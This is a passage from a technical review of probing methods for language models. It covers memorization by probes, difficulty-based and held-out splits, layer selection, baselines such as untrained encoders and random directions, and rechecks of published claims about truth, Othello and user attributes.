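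*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. The best probe in the forum study used layer 21 of 40, while the 2025 paper reports probes on the last layer, where a model is preparing its next token. The paper's probes were also trained with a penalty that favours using few entries of the vector. Two such probes can use different entries that contain the same information, so the low similarity is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion than the failed transfer.

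### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

A researcher can also make the test set harder than the training set. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, call this an extrapolation split. They gave every example a difficulty score, trained an MLP probe on BERT with the easy examples, and tested it on the hard ones. They usually left out examples of medium difficulty, which widened the gap between the two sets.

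A probe trained only on easy examples could score low on hard ones because they are hard for any probe. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore trained a control probe on examples of every difficulty and tested it on the same hard set. The gap between the two probes' scores measures how much training only on easy examples lowers accuracy. Having fewer training examples could account for part of the gap, but halving an ordinary training set at random lowered accuracy by at most 1 point.

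| Difficulty criterion | Training examples | Test examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, part of speech | Sentences under 17 words | Sentences over 29 words | At most 3 points below the control |
| Sentence length, dependency relations | Sentences under 17 words | Sentences over 29 words | Up to 8 points below an ordinary split |
| Distance between the words, dependency relations | Adjacent words | Words at least five positions apart | At most 46%, with the control at up to 85% |
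| Usual tag, part of speech | Words with their most frequent tag | Words with another tag | 23 to 42 points below an ordinary split, with the control 11 to 35 below |
| Speed of learning, both tasks | Examples that probes learn early | Examples that probes learn late | Accuracy collapses, while the control does about as well as on an ordinary split |
| Loss, part of speech | Examples with a low loss | Examples with a high loss | Mostly close to the control, but far below it in layers 6 to 8 |

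When data is split by difficulty, the choice of criterion matters more than the general idea of difficulty. Sentence length hardly tests a part-of-speech probe, because long sentences contain plenty of easy words. Using loss as the criterion is nearly circular, because it selects the examples that earlier probes got wrong. Kunz and Kuhlmann prefer two other criteria, the distance between words and whether a word has its usual tag. Both are easy to understand and clearly separate easy examples from hard ones.

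The usual-tag criterion is the most direct test for memorized word labels. Every word has a single tag in the training set, and every word that reappears in the test set has a different tag there. A lookup table would get all of these repeated words wrong, for the same reason that a memorizing probe fails on Yen's pairs. The probes scored very low on BERT's first layers, and much better on later ones. This is consistent with the probes relying on word identity in the first layers, where it was easiest to read, and on context after that.

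### Memorization or a change in the data

Failure on harder or unfamiliar data does not by itself show that a probe memorized. For example, a probe trained only on adjacent words may fail on distant words because its training data contains few or no examples of some relations. Adjacent words are typically linked by a few relations, such as an article and its noun, while a verb and the clause that depends on it are usually further apart. The probe can't name a relation that is absent from its training data. When Kunz and Kuhlmann added words two positions apart, the best accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The control probe does not rule out this explanation, because it had examples of every relation. A fairer comparison would test only relations that are common at both distances.

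Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that a probe's failure does not prove the knowledge is absent, since the probe may have learned another feature that worked equally well in training. They defend the method by arguing that probing produces too many false positives, which are currently a greater danger than false negatives. This is a reasonable default, but it makes success on a strict split more informative than failure.

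A probe can fail on negated statements for more than one reason. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. This would happen if a probe detected whether a city and a country belong together but ignored the word "not". It would also happen if the same facts appeared in both the training and test sets and the probe had memorized a label for each fact. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test on negated statements about new facts.

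A probe can also fail to generalize because of the encoder. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics with Llama 2 7B but succeeded for all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The method was the same, so the difference probably comes from how the two models represent truth.

Training on a mixture of data helps distinguish these explanations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on every type of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on a set of ordinary truth tasks. A single probe trained on all the types did well on all of them. The information was therefore available in a common form, and the narrow probe had found a direction that worked only on its own data. Memorization can't explain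 the mixed probe's success if the test items are new.

### Choosing a layer without using the test set

Language models have dozens of layers, and researchers often report the layer where a probe scores best. If they choose that layer by its test score, the reported accuracy is too high, even when no item appears in both the training and test data. Suppose probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 3.2 points, and the highest of 32 independent measurements will on average be almost 7 points too high. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real overestimate is smaller, but it can still exceed many published differences between probes.

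The usual remedy is to choose the layer on a separate validation set. Bhandari and colleagues chose each probe's layer by its AUROC on TriviaQA validation questions, then used that layer for every test set. For the three models, their MLP probes scored 0.814, 0.763 and 0.792 on the validation questions and 0.759, 0.687 and 0.732 on new TriviaQA questions. Some of the difference may come from how they built the sets, since they limited only the test set to one correct and one wrong answer per question. They had also used the validation questions to tune the probes and decide when to stop training, so the validation scores were not a fair estimate of performance.

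A validation set must also differ from the training set in the way that the test set does. If probes are nearly perfect on affirmative statements at both layer 4 and a middle layer, validation on those statements can't reveal that only the middle layer handles negation. Yen's results show the same problem even with pairs kept together. Average accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap examples was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), but on a new task, telling whether the model had restored a correct year or copied an altered one, AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Yen concludes that no rule for choosing the layer was reliable and recommends reporting results for all layers.

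Nested validation applies the same kind of split twice. For a probe that should work on new datasets, the steps are:

1. Set one dataset aside for the final test.
2. Hold out each of the remaining datasets in turn, train a probe at every layer on the others, and score it on the one held out.
3. Choose the layer and the regularization with the best average score.
4. Retrain with those settings on all the remaining datasets and test once on the dataset from step 1.
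5. Repeat the whole procedure with a different dataset set aside each time, and report every score as well as the average.

With five datasets, 32 layers and one regularization setting, this procedure requires training 640 probes to choose the layers and five more for the final tests. Linear probes take little compute to train once the activations are stored. If the chosen layer differs between rounds, the average result describes the whole procedure rather than any single layer. To test whether a probe works on new people or words, the researcher splits the data by groups of people or words instead of by dataset.

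The forum study of 18 datasets took some of these precautions. It chose its best probe by comparing pairs of probes on validation examples from datasets neither had trained on, and it reported results on separate test examples. But the validation and test examples came from the same 18 datasets, so the best probe's average of 92.8% recovered accuracy is a fair estimate for new examples from those datasets but probably too high for other datasets.

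## Baselines and explanations other than memorization

A probe that does well on withheld words, people or datasets cannot have memorized their labels, but its score may still have little to do with what the encoder learned. The wording of the input may reveal the label, or any network of the same design, trained or not, may preserve the relevant words. The two classes may also differ so much that almost any direction in the vector space separates them.

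### What each baseline can reject

Researchers test a rival explanation for a probe's score with a baseline, a probe given only the information that explanation relies on. If the probe on the encoder clearly does better than the baseline under the same split, the rival explanation can't account for the whole score.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | Hypothesis that a clear lead rejects | What remains possible |
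|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | One random vector per word type | Stored labels for single words account for the score | The probe uses similarities between words, or neighbouring words |
| Uncontextualized layer | The encoder's static word vectors | The word's own static vector accounts for the score | The probe uses the identities of neighbouring words |
| Untrained encoder | Vectors from the same architecture with random weights | The input and the architecture account for the score without training | Training improved something other than the property, such as how clearly the vectors record the context |
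| Text-only features | Word counts, text length and so on | Those features account for the score | The probe uses features of the text that the baseline lacks |
| Random directions | The encoder's vectors, projected onto an arbitrary direction | An arbitrary direction separates the classes as well | The probe's direction follows something else that differs between the classes |

Random vectors are a useful baseline only when words in the test set also appear in the training set. When the data is split by word type, random vectors carry no information about the test words, so beating them is no harder than beating a constant guess.

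### What the text gives away

Text-only baselines matter most when the two classes come from different sources. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark will use anything that separates the two sets of items. If one set is older than the other, a classifier can often tell them apart by topic and style without access to the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both a constant guess and a classifier trained on the prompt's text.

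This rule can shrink a result. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to predict which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The probe on the best layer scored 63.6%, against 10% for guessing, but a classifier on weighted word counts scored 54.6%. So only 9.0 of the probe's 53.6 points above chance go beyond what the word-count classifier achieved. With 800 test descriptions, the probe's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 9.0-point lead is probably not sampling noise.

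That lead could still come from knowledge of single words. A word-count classifier learns nothing about "petrified" if the word is missing from its 3,200 training descriptions, whereas a language model probably gives it a vector similar to that of "terrified". Sentence embeddings from another model make a stronger baseline because they capture such similarities. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used them, along with word counts and short word sequences, as baselines when testing whether Llama 3.1 8B encodes which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes were 79.1% accurate and the three baselines about 62%.

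### How much an untrained encoder explains

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes comparing a probe's score with scores from *B* untrained encoders, each with different random weights:

*p* = (1 + number of untrained encoders that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

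With *B* = 100, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT but did not significantly beat the untrained encoders at any layer. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the untrained encoders. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about part of speech, since much of it is already available in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

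The hypothesis a baseline tests depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomizes. A third experiment, on the locations of places in Pythia-160M, kept the static word vectors intact and randomized only the layers above them. A probe on the static vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. A probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, and probes on the final trained layers did significantly better. The comparison shows that the trained layers contributed something, but testing whether training the word vectors did would require resetting them too.

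A single untrained encoder is a poor baseline because its score depends on its random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that the scores of two randomly initialized versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. Many published differences between trained and untrained encoders are no larger than that.

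An untrained encoder may also match a trained one because the probing task is too easy. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could generate good molecules. The network had evidently learned something in training that these probes could not detect.

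Comparing against an untrained model is more informative when the label takes nontrivial computation. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied models that follow a chain of links from node to node, and its probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance. The input and the architecture therefore explain almost none of the trained model's score there.

### Adding a baseline instead of subtracting it

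Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, but this can hide information that the vectors contain and the baseline lacks. In the earlier example with 1,000 test tokens, a lookup table got 930 right. Suppose contextual vectors reveal the tags of all 500 tokens with ambiguous types and nothing about the rest. If a constant guess is right on 40% of the rest, a probe on these vectors scores 70.0%, 23.0 points below the table. Together, the vectors and the table could get 970 right, 4.0 points more than the table alone.

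Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this addition directly. If *b* is the baseline vector and *h* the representation, they train one probe on both vectors joined together and another on *b* joined to a vector of zeros. The result is

score(*b*, *h*) − score(*b*, 0).

Both probes can store a label for each word by reading *b*, so labels stored for single words largely cancel out. The method also helps answer the question that control tasks left open about ELMo. With ordinary subtraction of the static layer, layer 1 contains 0.20 bits of information about fine-grained part of speech and layer 2 contains 0.16. With conditional probing, they contain 0.21 and 0.20 bits. Most of layer 1's advantage therefore came from information already in the static vectors, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. For dependency relations, layer 1 keeps a clearer lead, with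 1.00 bits against 0.87.

### The context-only hypothesis

Even the information that a contextual vector adds may be only a record of the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested how much of that record can be recovered by training separate probes to predict a word, or one of its neighbours up to three positions away, from the word's vector alone. The probes had 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible words to predict. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both sides for the more distant words.

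| Word to name | BERT, best layer | Which layer | ELMo, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8 | 0 | 81.5 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 3 | 43.7 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 2 | 43.9 |
| Two positions away | 24.2 | 6 | 21.5 |
| Three positions away | 14.7 | 5 | 12.8 |

At BERT's static layer, probes identified neighbouring words with only 6% to 12% accuracy, which is possible because some words tend to occur together. The results probably understate how much information is available, since a probe that predicts the wrong form of a neighbouring word has still recovered something useful for most grammatical tasks.

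Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a rival explanation, the context-only hypothesis, in which the probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. If so, the encoder supplies only the words' identities, and the probe works out the grammar from them. They argue that a study claiming to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, but that no existing baseline makes this possible.

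This is clearly correct for random vectors, random labels and static vectors, because none of them gives the probe any context. An untrained encoder does provide context. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, probes tagged better from trained encoders than from untrained ones, even though the trained encoders held a less complete record of nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained encoder might compress the context better or record different parts of it.

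This reply makes the hypothesis very hard to reject. Suppose the trained encoder records neighbours in a way that groups determiners together and verbs together. A probe could then use "the identity of the neighbouring words" to succeed on words it had never seen, but many linguists would call that grouping grammatical knowledge. The conclusion that no baseline suffices is sound for strong claims, such as that BERT stores something like a parse tree, but too strict for the more modest claim that training made a property easier to extract, which a good untrained baseline can support. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves prefer to say that representations contain features that are more or less helpful for a task.

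A researcher can test a narrower version of the hypothesis by giving an MLP the static vectors of the word and its three neighbours on each side. If adding the contextual vector improves the score on new words, the information this MLP can extract from those seven static vectors does not explain the whole result, though more distant words might explain the improvement.

### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

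Traditional language software first tags parts of speech, then parses sentences, then handles tasks that involve meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that BERT's layers follow the same order: part of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and finally coreference.

Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the order in which probe accuracy peaks across layers may instead reflect which words probes recover best from each layer. Part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on the word and its direct neighbours, which probes recover best from layers 0 to 3. Parsing and semantic tasks depend on more distant words, which probes recover best from layers 5 and 6. Accuracy would then peak in the same order even if no layer performed a stage of grammatical analysis.

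Conditional probing partly supports this reading. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seems to fade in later layers, but Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already present in the static vectors fades. The rest remains accessible much deeper in the network. For named entities and sentiment, however, conditioning on the static vectors did not change the pattern. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but part-of-speech information was spread over more layers than its peak suggested.

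It is not clear which explanation is right, because tasks that need only local context also tend to come early in a traditional pipeline. A better test could compare part-of-speech decisions that depend on a distant word with semantic decisions that depend on an adjacent one. If the best layer depends on the distance to that word rather than the type of task, the explanation based on context is more likely to be right.

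### When an arbitrary direction works too

A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another can also succeed because the test groups are easy to separate. For example, Yen's probe for conflicts with a model's memory was tested on claims that the model had extracted from biographies with an altered year. It distinguished the 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year from the 62 in which it had copied the altered one, with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28.

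Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions, and 95% of the directions had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91. An AUROC of 0.09 separates the groups as well as 0.91 does, with the order reversed. The small sample can't explain this range, so the groups must differ along many directions. If the two groups had the same distribution of vectors, an AUROC from 108 and 62 independent claims would have a standard error of √(171/(12 × 108 × 62)), or 0.046, and most directions would score between 0.41 and 0.59.

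*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) explains how this can happen. Let *δ* be the difference between the class averages, Σ the covariance within each class, and *d* the length of the vectors. Along a random direction, the squared difference between the averages is |*δ*|<sup>2</sup>/*d* on average, and the variance within a class is tr(Σ)/*d*, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all *d* entries. The typical squared separation, in units of the variance, is therefore

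|*δ*|<sup>2</sup> / tr(Σ),

which does not shrink as the vectors get longer. By this approximation, the range of 0.09 to 0.91 would require |*δ*|<sup>2</sup> to be about 94% of tr(Σ), an unusually large difference between two groups.

Random directions do not always do so well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 100 test prompts with 100 prompts from real use, and random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average is uninformative because a direction and its opposite are equally likely, but the narrow spread shows that a random direction did not typically separate those classes. The spread has to be measured for each dataset.

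### Building the null and correcting for layers

A null distribution shows what scores to expect if the probe's direction is no better than an arbitrary one. For a probe trained on other data, a researcher can build it as follows:

1. Choose the layers, the test examples and the criterion for success before looking at the results.
2. Draw *K* random directions at each layer and compute their AUROC on the same examples as the probe's.
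3. At each layer, compute *p* = (1 + *m*)/(*K* + 1), where *m* is the number of random directions with an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the probe's.
4. Apply the Holm correction. With 21 layers, multiply the smallest *p*-value by 21, the next by 20 and so on, and raise any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it.

*K*, the number of draws, must be large enough for a result to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The smallest possible *p*-value before correction is 1/(*K* + 1), so testing 21 layers requires at least 419 draws to reach 0.05 after correction. Yen also trained 100 probes on shuffled labels, but the smallest possible adjusted value was 21/101, or 0.21, so no result could have been significant. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used 500 random directions for eight tests, which allows an adjusted value as low as 8/501, or 0.016.

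The way a researcher draws the directions can also decide the result. Yen drew 2,000 directions in each of three ways. When all directions were equally likely, only layer 28 was significant, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.02. Layer 28's adjusted *p*-value was 0.01 when the directions followed the covariance of the probe's training vectors. It was 0.15 when they followed the covariance of the claims' own vectors, and no layer was significant. Yen had decided beforehand that the probe should beat the null in at least half of the layers, but it did not.

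Directions that follow the covariance are more realistic, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but they can make the test too strict. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a few entries of the activation vectors in Llama and Qwen models are so large that nearly all such directions line up with them, and recommends standardizing every entry first. The paper found this problem in a different kind of test, but Yen's model is a Qwen, so the value of 0.15 may be too pessimistic.

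For paired data, *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a null that more closely follows how a difference-of-means probe is built. The researcher computes the difference between the two vectors in each pair, randomly flips the signs of these differences, and averages the results. This keeps the pairs and the scale of the vectors but removes the consistent link with the label.

The null should also include every choice the real probe benefited from. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), random directions had an average AUROC of 0.71 when each could use the best of 17 layers, chosen on validation data. The trained detector scored 0.95, so its margin was 0.24 over this null, rather than 0.45 over chance. If the probe trains on the same kind of data as the test set, random directions are too weak a comparison, and the researcher should retrain the probe on shuffled labels for each draw. In Braun's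 simulations, a test that did not refit the probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for one that did.

Beating the null still doesn't show what the probe detects. Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, and others identified without error which version of the biographies a claim came from. Because the groups are so easy to separate, the transferred probe's AUROC of 0.98 is weak evidence that the model uses one mechanism for both kinds of conflict.

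### Encoded does not mean used

A probe may correctly detect a property that the encoder does not need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In a control version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Two other versions kept the grammatical number of the subject or the object constant. The target words in the probes' test sets were new.

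The table gives probe accuracy in percent for recurrent encoders that average their outputs. Guessing would score 50%. The encoders started from either pretrained or random word vectors, and within each row both groups had the same amount of training data.

| Property | Pretrained vectors, property varied | Pretrained vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varied | Random vectors, property constant |
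|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probing accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property varied in training. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, which already contained information about tense and number. A researcher who probed only the ordinary encoder might have concluded that it had learned to use tense for its task.

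Probes can decode even random noise from an encoder's representations. In an artificial version of the task, the encoder had to compare the first letters of two strings, and half of the strings had the letter "c" inserted at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller encoders. An untrained network might preserve the letter too, so the result is stronger evidence that irrelevant information survives encoding than that training adds it.

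In large language models, too, a probe can recover information that the model does not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where a model had chosen the wrong one, when guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of syntax probes did not predict how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The accuracy of two of the three probes did correlate with performance on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to, but so did the accuracy of a control probe trained only on similarity between word meanings.

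To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. It first broke the probe's direction down into features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector with a small number of features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that were important only for the probe and 1% for random features.

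## Rechecking published probing results

Rosa, Musil and Mareček end *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* with a plan to measure memorization in earlier probing studies and reassess their results. They list seven studies that split their data without regard to words shared by the training and test sets, including Belinkov and colleagues' work on translation models. It is unclear whether they carried out the plan. Other researchers have since rechecked several well-known results, using filtered test sets and text-only baselines instead of the seen-unseen comparison.

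### Seventeen datasets of words and spans

The most thorough recheck covers edge probing, in which a probe predicts a label, such as "person" for "Barack Obama", from the vector of a word or longer span, or from the average of two spans' vectors. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets for ten tasks, all taken from two influential studies of contextual encoders.

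They first measured how many test examples a program could label without any vectors, using three heuristics. Exact lookup returns the label that the same span had in the training data. Frequency lookup uses how often the span had each label in training, and a baseline picks labels uniformly at random. Exact lookup solved between 3.35% of the test examples (noun relations in SemEval) and 98.06% (part of speech in OntoNotes).

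They then built a filtered test set for each heuristic by removing the examples that heuristic solved. They tested linear probes and MLPs on BERT, RoBERTa and versions of both with random weights. The table gives MLP accuracy in percent for BERT, before and after removing the examples that exact lookup solves. The paper reports relative drops, so the scores on the full test sets are calculated from those drops.

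| Dataset | Solved by exact lookup | Trained, full set | Untrained, full set | Trained, filtered | Untrained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 98.1 | 97.3 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Chunking (type of phrase) | 89.9 | 94.7 | 74.2 | 84.9 | 50.2 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 70.5 | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
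| Dependency edges, Penn Treebank | 68.0 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Dependency relations, Penn Treebank | 62.2 | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Relations between nouns, SemEval | 3.4 | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering lowered accuracy more for the untrained encoders than for the trained ones. In chunking, the untrained BERT lost 32.4% of its accuracy, while the trained one lost 10.36%. Coreference is among the 11 only after resampling, because 78% of its test examples had the same label. In four of the other six datasets, exact lookup solved relatively few examples, so filtering changed little.

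This partly vindicates the original claims about trained encoders. Critics had pointed out that untrained encoders often score almost as well, which suggested that the high scores came from the probes rather than the encoders. If the trained encoders' scores had depended on memorized labels, they should have dropped sharply, as the untrained encoders' scores did. Instead, the trained BERT still gets the part of speech right for 83% to 84% of the remaining words.

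The vindication is only partial because the trained encoders also lose accuracy. The words left after filtering are rarer and probably harder, and the study has no matched group of seen words that would separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorization. For dependency edges, the trained BERT leads the untrained one by less than 7 points after filtering, and a linear probe did slightly better on the untrained RoBERTa (64.2%) than on the trained one (63.9%).

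The filter also seems to differ from its description. According to the paper, exact lookup covers spans that had only one label in training. But 55% of the tokens in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, the source of the Penn Treebank data, belong to types with several tags, so this lookup could solve only about half of the tokens. The reported 97.1% probably counts every word that had the correct tag at least once in training. The filtered set would then contain new words and familiar words with a tag they never had in training. A probe that memorizes gets all of these familiar words wrong, which helps explain why the untrained encoder falls to 28.0% on OntoNotes.

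Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute the similar scores of trained and untrained encoders largely to repeated examples. Their results are weak evidence for this, because the trained BERT already led the untrained one by 14 points or more on six of the seven full test sets in the table. Voita and Titov found near-ties with an untrained ELMo that kept its trained static vectors, whereas every weight in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's untrained encoder was random. Filtering repeated examples from Voita and Titov's test sets would test the explanation more directly.

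### The challenge to description length

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether probes need the description-length scores that Voita and Titov proposed. They start from a standard result for a model with *p* parameters and *n* labels, in which the code length is approximately

−log<sub>2</sub> *P*(labels | best-fitting model) + (*p*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *n*

when *n* is large. The second term is the cost of the model, and it does not depend on the vectors. Two encoders with the same linear probe would therefore incur the same cost, and only the quality of the fit would distinguish them. An ordinary probe measures that as well.

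The approximation fails at the sizes used in probing. A linear probe that predicts 45 tags from ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors has 46,125 parameters. With about 930,000 labelled words, the approximation's second term alone is 457 kilobits. Voita and Titov's whole online code for ELMo's first layer was only 96 kilobits, even with a much larger probe. The terms the approximation leaves out therefore can't be negligible, and they may differ between encoders.

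The experimental argument is better. Once the test set contains no repeated examples, plain accuracy usually separates trained from untrained encoders. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their conclusion to large datasets and say it is not a general criticism of description-length probes.

### What earlier studies covered

For the Holmes benchmark, Waldis and colleagues searched about 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023 and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic properties. These studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but very unevenly. They tested BERT on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa on 42%. Even the most common task, part-of-speech tagging, was tested on only 23% of the models. The studies included almost no recent large models.

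About 74% of the studies used a trained classifier, the type of probing in which memorization can occur. Only 12.5% were mainly about method, and those covered 36 tasks and 24 models. The review sorts the studies by task, model and method but doesn't count how many used control tasks, untrained encoders or splits by word, so there is no good estimate of how many published results need rechecking.

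Holmes applies two controls, random labels and description length. To save computation, Waldis and colleagues measured selectivity only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters, where it averaged 0.31. Selectivity had a correlation of 0.65 with the probes' scores, which they take as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. But selectivity is calculated partly from the score, so the two would tend to rise together even if the probes memorized. Where a dataset came without a split, the researchers divided its examples 70/10/20, which doesn't by itself prevent the same word from appearing in both training and test data.

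### Claims about large language models

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked four prominent claims about what language models represent. For each one, Garg trained classifiers or regressions on simple features of the input, such as short sequences of letters, and called the resulting score the floor. The share of the remaining range that the probe covers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

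with the ceiling set to 1.

The table compares published scores with floors. The rows for places and dates use *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of variance explained, and the other rows use accuracy. Where a row has two published scores, the first is for a smaller Llama 2 model and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter one.

| Claim | Published probe | Floor | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
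| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.22, 0.36 | 0.33 | No |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Dates of books, films and songs | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.45 | Partly |
| Othello board as black or white, linear probe | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.80 | No |
| Othello board as mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.99 (Garg's rerun) | 0.81 | Yes |
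| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Truth, from cities to negated cities | 0.75, 0.37 | 0.35 | Only for the smaller model |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | Undecided |
| User's gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | Undecided |

**Othello.** Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which a new disc can flip the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues (2022) found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Garg's floor records who placed each disc but ignores all flips. A linear probe for black and white discs does no better than this floor, and adding the activations to the placement features changed accuracy by only −0.001. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead, adding the activations raises accuracy by 0.18, so the model does track flips in that form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*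 (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) also supports the claim that models trained on Othello represent the board. It trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to match their features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Because the method was unsupervised, a probe memorizing labels is unlikely to explain the result.

**Truth.** Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that linear probes separate true from false statements. On two datasets of number comparisons, the label can be predicted from wording alone with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe that succeeds when trained and tested there is little evidence that the model encodes truth. The probe's success on Spanish-English translations after training on these comparisons is much better evidence, because a text classifier trained the same way performs at chance on the translations.

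The test on negated cities has a different problem, because it repeats every city-country pair from the training data with "not" inserted and the label reversed. Garg's text classifier had memorized some of the pairs and scored 0.35, below chance. The probe on the largest model scored 0.37, perhaps partly because of memorized pairs. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also used the same facts in affirmative training statements and negated test statements. Memorized facts would have pushed its scores below 0.5, so they can't explain the probes that succeeded, although the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By contrast, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two-way truth probes transferred poorly and seemed to follow directions that only partly reflect truth.

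**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat. A text classifier that uses only word and letter sequences predicts all four about as well. However, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself wrote the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and the text they wrote revealed that attribute. Garg therefore rightly concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The text classifier's accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, so part of its original score came from the writing style of the generating model.

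Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models that separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used averaged static word vectors as a stronger baseline. These reached 0.85 to 0.88, so much of the separation is available from vocabulary alone. The static vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the original study reports that all 25 models could separate the two. This second test is better evidence that the models add something beyond vocabulary.

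### Hallucination detectors

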